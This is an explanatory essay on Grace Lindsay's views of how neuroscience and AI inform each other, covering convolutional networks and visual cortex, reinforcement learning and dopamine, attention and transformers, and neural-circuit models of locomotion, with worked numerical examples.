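# Grace Lindsay on what neuroscience and AI can offer each other

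## Who Grace Lindsay is and the question she addresses

Grace Lindsay is a computational neuroscientist at New York University who studies the brain by building mathematical and computer models of it. She thinks that brain research gave artificial intelligence some important ideas, but that AI can keep improving without becoming more like a brain. She also thinks neuroscience may now have more to gain from the exchange than AI does.

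In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Lindsay traced a common kind of image-recognition network back to experiments on cats. She noted that engineers refine such networks to score better on standard image tests, not to make them more like biology. At an NYU workshop in March 2023, she told the audience, "Honestly, it's neuroscience that would benefit the most, I think," according to George Musser's report for The Transmitter, *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* (2024).

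Artificial neural networks differ from brains in nearly every physical detail, yet some predict the activity of real neurons better than any earlier method did. This raises the question of what people can learn about the brain from such networks.

As an undergraduate at the University of Pittsburgh, Lindsay studied neuroscience and philosophy and doubted that mathematics had much to offer the study of the mind. A talk by Brent Doiron, who studies networks of brain cells, persuaded her otherwise, and she dropped philosophy for computer science and mathematics, according to Pitt Magazine's *Math on the Mind* (2023). She earned her doctorate in Ken Miller's lab at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where she worked on top-down attention (the selection of information according to a current goal). She then held a fellowship at University College London that linked a theory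 unit with an institute for experiments on neural circuits. Stories of WiN's *Dr. Grace Lindsay* describes her building models there that a mouse vision lab could test directly.

During those years she also wrote *Models of the Mind* (2021), a popular account of how physics, engineering and mathematics have contributed to brain research. In an essay in The Transmitter's *Thinking about neuroscience* (2024), she wrote that her research for the book taught her that outsiders bring new tools to a field and also change its habits. Biologists, for instance, began posting papers before peer review through contact with physics and computer science. She opened her NYU lab in 2022, and part of it now applies computer vision to satellite images for climate research. As of November 2026, her Transmitter profile, *Grace Lindsay*, still listed her as an assistant professor of psychology and data science.

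### What an artificial neural network computes

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not, a piece of history that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) retells. Units in today's networks usually give graded outputs. Each one multiplies every incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function *f* that is not a straight line:

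*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *b* is an adjustable offset that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. A common choice of *f* turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and no offset. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) considers this the same basic function that a real neuron performs, which is to take a weighted sum of its inputs and transform it nonlinearly into an output.

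A layer is a group of units at the same stage of processing. In an image classifier, the first layer works on pixel values, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last has one unit for each category the network can assign. Without the bend in *f*, a stack of layers, however deep, could compute only a single weighted sum.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and the network's first answers are accordingly useless. For each training example a program measures the error *E* between the network's answer and the correct one, works out how *E* would change if a given weight grew slightly, and moves that weight a small step the other way:

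*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* is the size of the step. If the unit above ought to have produced 1, *E* is half the squared difference and *η* is 0.1, the weights move to 0.84 and −0.38 and the output rises from 0.6 to 0.65. A weight deep inside a large network is harder to adjust, because it affects the error only by way of everything downstream. Backpropagation is the procedure that solves this. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to give every weight its share of the correction.

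Neuroscientists generally doubt that brains learn by backpropagation, and some see this as a reason not to use networks trained that way as models of the brain. Lindsay replies in the 2020 review that most methods for fitting models in her field were never meant to mimic biological learning, so one can regard backpropagation as "just another parameter fitting technique". Her reply works for claims about what a trained visual system does, but it doesn't help explain how an animal came to have that system. Lindsay thinks comparisons with more biologically plausible training methods could be informative.

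### Two directions of exchange

Findings about nervous systems can suggest how to build AI programs, and scientists can use AI systems as models of brains or as tools for studying them. The National Academies' *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* reports that several researchers see the relationship between the two fields as symbiotic. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), however, write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that both fields have made significant progress in the past few years with only loose connections between them.

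The word "NeuroAI" covers both what AI can offer neuroscience and what neuroscience can offer AI, which causes some confusion. Grace Hwang is a program director at the US National Institutes of Health who helped to organise a NeuroAI workshop there in 2024. In the podcast interview *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), she said that some people take the term to mean using AI to understand neuroscience, while others take it to mean using insights from neuroscience to improve AI. For the workshop, she wanted work in which each field contributes to the other. She also admitted that she used the label "begrudgingly" because "AI" had become so fashionable.

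Two papers from Lindsay's lab show the difference because they use much the same spinal cord circuit for opposite purposes. For each limb, mammals have one group of neurons that drives bending and another that drives straightening. Each group inhibits the other, so the limb swings back and forth. Connections between the limbs' circuits determine the gait by making the limbs move together or alternate. The rhythm does not require the brain proper. In classic experiments, animals with most of the brain severed from the spinal cord could still walk on a treadmill.

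In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024) built this circuit into the controller of a four-legged robot. They tuned the rhythm-generating part by hand and froze it, then let training fill in connections that biologists have not worked out. For comparison, they trained a plain network with two layers of 256 units and no built-in structure for walking. Both performed about equally well in simulation, but the spinal design needed less data and far fewer adjustable parameters. The physical robot fell over immediately when controlled by the plain network, but walked with the spinal design. This is good evidence that structure borrowed from biology can help in this task, but it does not show that biology is the best source, since the plain network had no built-in structure at all and engineers have other ways of supplying it.

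*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to learn about the animal. The body is a simulated rat with 38 controllable movements, compared with the robot's 12, and the network is a hypothesis about real spinal cells. The team could therefore delete a cell type and observe the effect. In mice, removing two populations, V0v and V0d, abolishes the trot and leaves only a bounding gait. Silencing the same populations in the model also turned the trot into a bound. When the team gradually reduced their activity, the trot held until about 35 per cent of the normal level and had given way to bounding by about 10 per cent. Experimenters can test this prediction in animals.

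### What makes a network a model of a brain

The robot controller only has to produce walking, but the rat network also has to produce it the way a rat does. In her 2020 review, Lindsay quotes earlier work that distinguishes functional models from mechanistic ones. A functional model is meant only to match a system's outputs when given the same inputs. A mechanistic model is also meant to have components that parallel the system's physical parts. A program that sorts photographs as people do is a functional model of human sorting, however it works inside. If somebody proposes that its early stages correspond to particular areas of the visual brain, it becomes a mechanistic model too, and each proposed match can be wrong separately.

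Lindsay treats convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, as mechanistic models of the visual system. Engineers deliberately built some similarities to the visual system into CNNs, so those similarities are weak evidence that the models are accurate. She therefore also expects a CNN to match the brain in ways that nobody engineered.

By that standard the rat results are mixed. The network produced realistic joint angles and ground forces, although training rewarded it only for keeping to a target speed and for its standing pose. The timing of the steps is weaker evidence, because the team had tuned the circuit's bursts to the timescales of real rats. The switch from trot to bound also came from earlier spinal models, and the new finding is that it still happens when the circuit has to drive a body. The model's steps are too long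 at middling speeds, and its knees and elbows bend too little as the leg swings.

Lindsay thinks a mechanistic model can leave out quite a lot of biology. Leaving out details does not necessarily make CNNs a poor model of the visual system, she writes; "it simply makes them an abstract one". In a New Books Network interview, available in transcript as Podchaser's *Grace Lindsay, "Models of the Mind"* (2025), she explained the point with an old joke in which a farmer asks a physicist why his cow gives no milk, and the physicist begins by assuming a spherical cow. Such simplification is absurd when done badly, but when done well it lets a scientist think a problem through without being distracted by details that do not matter to the question. The need to simplify arises even with two neurons, where one excites the other and the other inhibits it in return. Extra input to the first drives the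 second, which shuts down the first, which removes the second's drive, and it is already hard to say in words what the pair will do.

Simplification also has drawbacks, though, as Lindsay's own examples show. Engineers' mathematics of communication helped neuroscientists while they could think of nerves as telephone wires. It helped less once they asked how the brain changes information, which a telephone wire is not supposed to do. Some details also make sense only when they are included alongside others. In most CNNs, one unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas connections between visual areas in the brain come mostly from excitatory cells. Lindsay points out that correcting this in a model may mean adding local inhibitory cells at the same time.

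A harder problem comes from work on the small circuit that paces a lobster's digestion. This work, which Lindsay described in the same interview, found that different animals can produce the same rhythm with differently connected neurons. If that holds for brains generally, as she expects, a network can reproduce an animal's behaviour exactly through a different mechanism. Matching outputs would then never be enough to establish a mechanistic model, and researchers would have to compare the network's parts with the brain's.

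In her 2022 paper, Lindsay proposed using artificial networks to test the methods neuroscientists use to analyse recordings. This use avoids most of this difficulty because the network only has to produce data that fit the method's assumptions. If two animals of different species perform the same task, a useful method should reveal something about each of them, even if they solve the task differently. The same applies to a network and a brain.

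### Which texts carry her views

The most reliable guide to Lindsay's views is the work she wrote alone: two review articles from 2020 (the one on CNNs and another on attention in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning), the 2022 paper and the book. The reviews still require some care, since they consist largely of other people's findings.

Joint papers are weaker evidence of her personal opinions. According to the contribution statement of the 2026 rat paper, she helped conceive, supervise and edit the work, while the two first authors wrote the original draft. In 2019 she signed a paper with many colleagues, including the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. As Musser summarises it, they argued that scientists should explain brain function through network architecture and learning algorithms, and less through fine-grained biological mechanisms. Writing alone in 2022, Lindsay cited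 that programme as the choice of scientists who would largely give up on a compact account of how a trained network works. She did not go that far herself, a reservation that someone relying on the 2019 paper would miss. She wrote that there is no guarantee of a satisfying account, but that it seems reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value.

Lindsay's remarks in the press are her own words, but reporters selected them. This includes the 2023 workshop remarks, which matter a good deal for her claim about neuroscience. The New Books Network interview runs about 45 minutes and gives far more context. Its transcript is machine-made, though, and turns Columbia's "Center for Theoretical Neuroscience" into "Center for the Records Neuroscience", so it conveys her meaning fairly well but is unreliable for her exact phrasing.

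That interview, released in March 2025, is also the fullest statement of her recent views. The other recent sources are mainly the joint rat paper and a 2025 notice on the Lindsay Lab website for a research post on attention in models that handle both images and text. The lack of other recent sources matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because her two reviews came out before ChatGPT existed. When asked in the interview what she would add to her book, she described these models as "less related to the brain" in how they are built, how they learn and how they function. She thought she would have tried to say something about them, but was not sure where they belonged in a book about studying the brain.

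## Convolution and reinforcement learning: ideas that travelled in both directions

In her 2020 review, Lindsay traces convolutional neural networks (CNNs) back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from neurons in cats' V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel found two main types of cell. A simple cell fires most when a bar of light or dark appears in one place and at one angle, and it fires less as the bar turns away from that angle. A complex cell also has a preferred angle, but it responds just as strongly to a bar in any of several nearby places. They concluded that each complex cell probably takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but slightly different places.

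In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned these findings into a working model of vision, the Neocognitron. It has S-cells, modelled on simple cells, and C-cells, modelled on complex cells. A sheet of S-cells applies the same small grid of weights at every location in an image, so its cells all detect the same feature, each in a different place. Each C-cell combines several S-cells from a single sheet. Fukushima then fed the C-cells' output into another layer of S-cells, and repeated the pattern several times. Lindsay explains that this repetition makes the Neocognitron a model of the whole ventral stream, the chain of visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) involved in recognising objects.

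### How convolution works

Modern CNNs keep both steps. Convolution slides a small filter across the image, as the S-cells do, and max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which has much the same effect as a complex cell.

A row of five pixels can show how this works, with 1 for bright, 0 for dark, and the filter (−1, +1). At each position, the network multiplies the left pixel by −1 and the right pixel by +1, then adds the two. The result is 1 wherever a bright pixel follows a dark one. The network then sets negative results to zero and takes the larger number in each pair of results.

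| Image | After the filter | Negatives set to zero | Maximum of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the second row, the bright patch has moved one pixel to the left and the final result is the same. In the third row, it has moved one pixel to the right of where it started, and the result changes because the edge has crossed into the second pair. One round of filtering and pooling therefore tolerates only small movements. A CNN builds up tolerance to larger ones by repeating these steps, with many filters in each layer and weights set by training.

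In 1989 a small CNN trained by backpropagation learned to classify handwritten digits. CNNs did not become popular until 2012, when an eight-layer one called AlexNet far surpassed the previous best results on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Lindsay concludes that the basic features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, and that "they simply needed appropriate learning algorithms and data".

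That is a claim about what is sufficient for vision, and AlexNet supports it well. But the word "simply" leaves out a good deal of engineering. Convolutional networks were already being trained with backpropagation in 1989, and getting from recognising digits to AlexNet took another 23 years, more than a million labelled photographs and much faster computers.

### Using the networks to predict neurons

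Two years after AlexNet, neuroscience benefited from CNNs in turn. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) asked whether a network built to recognise objects would also predict the activity of neurons in V4 and IT, which most earlier models had failed to do. They implanted electrodes in two macaques and recorded from 128 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects from eight categories, including faces, boats and chairs, in widely varying positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds.

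The team first ran thousands of candidate networks on the same images. Networks that sorted the objects better also tended to predict activity in IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks the team optimised for sorting.

They then built a stronger network with four layers, choosing its design with pictures of entirely different objects. For each recording site, they found the weighted sum of the network's units that best matched the site's responses to some of the images, then used those weights to predict its responses to the others. The top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the variation at the median IT site, after allowing for random differences between repeated viewings of the same image, which was almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7 per cent at the median V4 site, compared with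 34.1 per cent for the best alternative model.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether knowing what is in a picture would be enough to predict neurons that respond to faces or chairs. They used a hypothetical observer that knew every image's category perfectly. It predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained practically nothing in V4. The V4 result is therefore the more impressive of the two, since the team had optimised the network only for its final output. The network still left about half of the explainable variation unexplained. The team also used recordings to fit the weighted sums, so the results don't mean that any single unit in the network behaves like a particular neuron.

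Lindsay concludes only that such matches suggest the architecture and the task have "some similarity to the architecture and purpose of the visual system". She also describes a tougher test, in which researchers used a CNN to design images that would activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible. The images looked unnatural and were unlike anything in the network's training set, yet they pushed the neurons beyond their normal firing rates. A model that had only learned regularities in ordinary photographs would probably have failed this test.

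### Where the match breaks down

Computer vision researchers do not aim to match the brain, so a network that improves by their standards can become a worse model of it. Lindsay notes that very deep networks may do better on image tests while the correspondence between their layers and the brain's visual areas breaks down. Outperforming people is also a success in computer vision, but neuroscientists treat it as a mismatch because they want a model to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes.

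CNNs often make different mistakes from people. Noise and blur usually reduce their accuracy more, and several studies in Lindsay's review found that they rely too much on texture and too little on shape. CNNs resembled biological vision on roughly half of a set of tests based on findings about human perception.

Some of these differences may arise because signals in a standard CNN travel only forwards, while the brain also sends them sideways within an area and back from later areas to earlier ones. Lindsay therefore treats a standard CNN as a model of only the very first stages of visual processing, and advises experimenters to show images briefly when comparing animals with a CNN. Her later work includes networks with sideways or backward connections. In the abstract of a talk for the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*, she reports that these networks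 reproduce broad patterns in how people recognise objects in dynamic scenes, but that networks with different kinds of connection use different strategies to do so.

Bowers and colleagues had discussed how little such models connect with the psychological literature. In 2023 Lindsay and a large group of other researchers replied that the failures of particular models drive progress (Golan et al., 2023). This is reasonable as long as each new model passes the test its predecessor failed and still passes the earlier ones. Otherwise researchers could keep replacing models indefinitely without getting closer to an accurate model of the visual system.

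The correspondence between layers and areas has held up fairly well since her review. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) again found that earlier layers best predict V4 and later layers best predict IT. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best matched V4 was higher than the layer that best matched V1. In an untrained network of the same design, the same layer best matched both areas, so the order depends on training and not just on stacking layers.

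More recently, *STSBench* introduced a dataset for modelling neurons in the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that processes motion, among other things. The paper notes that comparatively few studies have examined this pathway with natural images or videos. *Mouse vs. AI* (2025) is a competition built around a visual task that mice also performed. Entrants submit artificial agents, and the organisers score them on how well they cope with unfamiliar visual disturbances and how well their internal activity predicts the activity of more than 19,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Lindsay had asked for work of this kind in 2020, when she wrote that CNNs matched rodents much less well than primates and that classifying images is a small part of what animals use vision for.

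### Gershman's objection

The history so far suggests that neuroscience has contributed considerably to AI, but Samuel Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, thinks it has contributed less than people say. In his view, AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

Convolution is one of Gershman's main examples. A CNN is built on the assumption that the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another, and he argues that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this from the start. Their 1959 paper described simple cells whose receptive fields (the regions of the visual field they respond to) differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 they reported that receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze.

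The unbiological assumption that a filter has the same weights at every position was very useful. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into an image of 100 by 100 pixels in 9,216 positions. A network would have to learn 230,400 weights for that one feature if each position had its own, but it has to learn only 25 if all positions share them.

The variety among simple cells that Gershman cites does not by itself contradict the design of a CNN, because each layer has many filters and can apply every one of them across the whole image. The 1974 finding is stronger evidence against that design, because it means that the mix of filters changes across the visual field.

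Lindsay had conceded the main point four years earlier, in a review that lists weight sharing among the limitations of CNNs. She writes that cells responding to a given angle are found all over the visual field, but that the brain does not achieve this by sharing weights. Either genes ensure that the same features recur everywhere, or each part of the visual system learns them from experience.

Gershman also argues more generally that nobody can find a computational principle just by looking at recordings. A researcher needs some idea of what to look for, and in neuroscience that idea has often come from outside the field, as information theory did. Fukushima's choices support this to some extent. He kept the step from simple to complex cells but left out the cells' sensitivity to motion and their differing responses to the two eyes, and he could not have learned from the recordings alone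 which details mattered.

Even so, the arrangement he kept was Hubel and Wiesel's own interpretation of their data, and engineers still use a version of it. That part of Lindsay's account holds up, as does her claim that the features found in V1 can support vision. The history doesn't establish that AI needed neuroscience to arrive at this arrangement, and Lindsay doesn't claim that it did. An engineer who wants to detect edges anywhere in a picture has good reason to reuse one filter, even without Hubel and Wiesel's evidence from cats. Gershman's view of which field gained more is close to Lindsay's remark in 2023 that neuroscience would benefit most.

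Gershman suggests that AI researchers look for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track. Reinforcement learning is a famous example.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards for what it does instead of being told the right answer. One of its central ideas came from psychology. According to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, an animal learns only when an outcome differs from what it expected. Applied mathematicians were meanwhile developing methods by which artificial agents could learn to make good decisions, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some of these methods shared important features with the psychologists' models. Temporal difference learning, which Richard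 Sutton published in 1988, is the best-known example. It uses this prediction error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *V* is the total future reward the learner expects from a given situation. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner multiplies the error by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to *V*(now).

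Suppose a light comes on, a reward of 1 follows, and then nothing else happens. Let *γ* be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The light's value starts at 0, so the first reward produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value rises to 0.5. The second reward produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. With more repetitions, the value approaches 1 and the error at the time of the reward shrinks towards zero.

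The light also comes to produce an error. If it appears without warning, the learner expects nothing just before it, so after two rewards the error is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. If no reward follows, the error is then 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, fire in a pattern much like the error in temporal difference learning. In recordings from monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that these neurons fired in a burst when an unexpected reward arrived. Once the animals had learned that a signal predicted the reward, the burst came at the signal instead, and firing dipped if the reward did not follow. Starkweather and Uchida call the correspondence between the neurons and the error exceptional.

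Gershman's objection is stronger here than it is for convolution. Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, drawing on largely the same experiments, but only the later work used temporal difference learning. Gershman notes that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they might have found it in 1981. They found it by working out what problem a learner has to solve, and the dopamine evidence came later still. AI therefore owed something to the psychology of animal behaviour and very little to brain recordings. The episode fits the theme of Lindsay's *Models of the Mind*, since the mathematics came from outside neuroscience.

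Neuroscientists have continued to borrow ideas from AI. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, cites work from 2020 suggesting that dopamine neurons might implement distributional reinforcement learning. In this method, which deep learning researchers had popularised, a program learns the range of rewards that might follow, not just the average.

Jeong and colleagues have proposed a rival to the standard account, in which learning works backwards from a reward to whatever came before it. But according to an essay in The Transmitter, temporal difference learning also has a backward-looking form, so the backward direction may not be the critical difference between the theories.

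### Three kinds of training compared

Lindsay's review covered three ways of training a visual network. Supervised learning uses correct answers, unsupervised learning looks for structure in images without labels, and reinforcement learning uses rewards. She remarked that it would be interesting to compare what networks learn through reinforcement with what they learn in other ways, and to compare both with data from brains. A year later, she and three co-authors did so in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs emerge from supervised, unsupervised, and reinforcement learning* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021), using eight kinds of trained network with the same convolutional design.

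The images showed the world from the viewpoint of a simulated rodent, which had learned by reinforcement to perform tasks such as jumping over gaps and searching a maze. The team used the rodent's own visual network as one of the eight. They trained four supervised networks to predict the coming reward, the task in progress, the rodent's orientation, or all three. Of the three unsupervised networks, two learned to reconstruct an image, and the third, a contrastive network, learned to tell whether two images were consecutive.

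To compare the networks, the researchers measured how differently each one responded to every pair of test images, then checked whether pairs that produced similar responses in one network also did so in the others. The networks were fairly similar in their early layers and diverged in later ones. On average, the reinforcement network differed most from the rest. Each of its units responded to fewer images, and its activity was more varied. Accounting for 85 per cent of the variation in its last layer took 22 independent patterns of activity, compared with an average of about 11 or fewer for each of the other trained networks.

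The team tested whether this was because the rodent has a complicated body to steer, with 38 controllable movements. They trained another network to copy the rodent's movements using the rodent's vision and its sense of its own body. Training reduced the output of the visual part to zero, and the network did just as well without it. Yet the rodent cannot do its tasks blind, so the researchers inferred that it uses vision to identify goals and plan further ahead. They concluded that neuroscientists who study one part of a larger system in isolation will gain only a limited understanding of what that part does.

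They also compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice viewing natural scenes. The reinforcement network, the contrastive network and the supervised network that predicted reward gave the best matches overall. One layer of the reinforcement network gave the best match in all five areas.

This is suggestive, but the evidence that reward was the cause is weak. Lindsay and colleagues had only one reinforcement network, against three copies of each of the others, and some individual contrastive networks beat it in particular areas. A good model of the visual system should also match early areas with early layers and later areas with later layers, but here a single layer did best for every area. The reinforcement network was also trained as part of an agent with a memory and a sense of its own body, which the others lacked, so reward may not explain the difference.

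Results from primates point the other way for part of the visual system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) trained networks by reinforcement to play a 3D computer game. These networks predicted responses in early areas such as V1 and V2 about as well as a supervised network did, but were worse at predicting responses in higher areas. The best way to train a model may therefore depend on which animal, and which part of its visual system, the model is meant to explain.

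## Attention: one word for different mechanisms

The word "attention" covers many computations, whereas convolution and prediction error are each a single computation that engineers and neuroscientists can both write down. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defined attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". This definition is broad enough to include both brains and programs, but it describes what attention achieves without specifying the mechanism.

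The most general kind of biological attention is arousal, or overall alertness. Animals do well at difficult tasks when moderately alert and badly when drowsy or overexcited. Lindsay finds no obvious counterpart to arousal in AI.

Spatial attention selects a place. People usually do this by moving their eyes, several times a second, to point their sharpest vision at it, which psychologists call overt attention. Covert attention shifts while the eyes stay still. In a typical experiment, a person stares at a central point while a cue marks where a faint striped pattern will probably appear. People judge the pattern better when the cue is right than when it is wrong. Neurons that represent the cued place typically fire 20 to 30 per cent more, although the image reaching the eye is the same.

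Feature attention selects a colour, a shape or an orientation. When someone searches for something red, neurons that respond most strongly to red become more active across the whole visual field. Both spatial and feature attention can be top-down, meaning that they follow the person's goal. But a sudden flash or one red shape among black ones can also capture attention against that goal.

### How machine attention works

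An early use of attention in artificial neural networks was translation. Before attention, one network, the encoder, compressed every sentence, long or short, into a single vector (a list of numbers) of the same length, and a second network, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector. With attention, the encoder keeps a separate vector for each word of the original sentence, and the decoder uses a different mixture of these vectors for each word of the translation.

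The network makes the mixture in three steps. First, it gives each input word *i* a score *s*ᵢ, which depends on that word's vector and on the decoder's current state. Second, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*α*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Third, the network multiplies each word's vector *v*ᵢ by its weight and adds up the results:

*c* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

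Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' vectors are the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the output is about 7.1. For the next word of the translation, the scores might change to 0, 1 and 2, which would change the output to about 4.2. Attention here is a limited resource in the sense that the weights always add up to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it.

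In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which applies these steps within a single sentence. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each word. The score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Self-attention then re-encodes every word as a weighted mix of all the values. Whittington, Warren and Behrens give the example "the cat sat ? the mat" in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021). The query from the gap might match the keys of "cat", "sat" and "mat", and the mix of their values helps the network predict "on".

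### Lindsay's comparison with the brain

Lindsay finds the closest match between machines and biology in visual spatial attention. Some networks use "hard" attention, which picks one part of an image at a time. One such network, from 2014, takes a series of glimpses, each sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges, and learns by reinforcement where to look next. The process resembles eye movements. "Soft" attention multiplies the activity at each location by a weight, which resembles covert attention (attending without moving the eyes) in both its effect and its arithmetic.

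Lindsay thinks self-attention is less like biological attention than the earlier translation method was. In that method, the decoder worked through a sentence step by step, and its state at each step determined which input words counted. Self-attention relies much less on this kind of recurrence, which the brain needs both to process language and to select what to attend to. It also has no obvious top-down signal, because the words in the encoder affect one another regardless of what the decoder needs. She sees self-attention mainly as a way to encode each word well in its context.

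She suggests that its closest analogue in psychology may be priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes the next. People may recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". The analogy suits today's chatbots better than the encoder she was describing. Priming works only forwards in time, and in most models that generate text, each word likewise draws only on the words before it. In that encoder, later words also change the encoding of earlier ones.

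Chatbots also complicate her point about top-down signals. A user's instruction is part of the text, so it can change how much weight the model gives to the rest of the text when it processes later words. The goal affects the selection as part of the input, whereas in the brain, prefrontal areas appear to send the goal back to the visual areas by a separate route.

By 2020 the transformer was the standard design for machine translation. Lindsay pointed out that machine learning can make great progress without its models becoming any more like brains. She warned that neither great success nor a name borrowed from psychology is evidence that a program works like a brain.

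### Transformers and the brain since 2020

Later tests on images mostly support her. Vision transformers treat patches of an image much as language models treat words. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) tested five families of these networks and found that self-attention grouped parts of an image with similar features, such as the same colour. When one item differed from the rest, the networks generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background, whereas people notice the odd one out almost at once.

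Self-attention can do more than grouping, however. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that attending to dissimilar patches can provide useful context. Grouping may also contribute to attention to whole objects. In *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans*, a model spreads attention step by step from one dot in a picture to another, and the researchers compared this with how quickly people responded. But the repeated steps are a kind of loop, which is one of the things Lindsay found lacking in self-attention.

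Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, one of the most enthusiastic advocates of NeuroAI, called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. He said they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain and succeed basically because they suit current graphics chips. This was an expert's impression, not a test result, and he admitted in the same interview that he had wrongly expected language models without experience of the physical world to be no good.

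Research on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, is the best evidence against Zador's view. Whittington and colleagues trained a modified transformer to predict what an agent would see as it moved around a grid. If the agent sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west, the network should predict the cat, even if the agent has never gone west from the pig. The network's codes for position came to resemble the activity of grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

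Whittington and colleagues also showed that an existing model of the hippocampus retrieves memories by nearly the same formula as self-attention. Both compare the current position with stored positions, then return a weighted sum of what the agent saw at those positions. The main difference is that the hippocampal model has no softmax. They base their claim of a close relationship on this mathematics, not on the resemblance to grid cells, so the claim depends on how accurate the hippocampal model is. They also had to alter the transformer to calculate each position code from the previous one and the agent's last move, which reintroduced recurrence.

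Others have extended the comparison with memory. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that the brain stores keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. They compare this to a book, where the index helps a reader find a passage but the text holds its meaning. How neurons would do this is still unknown. In *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, Granier and Senn (2025) show how circuits linking the cortex and the thalamus could be wired to perform self-attention, but this is also a theoretical proposal.

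Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of memory inside 11 language models. A model might read that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. In a separate text, Daisy has a daughter, Eve, who has a daughter, Fiona. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity for the first "Beth" with its activity for "Eve", then asked about Alice's family. The model's answers described Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had evidently stored the name separately from the person's place in the family tree. Changing a small set of keys and values also implanted false memories, which changed the answers in predictable ways. Theorists have proposed a similar separation in animal brains, but the experiment tested only language models.

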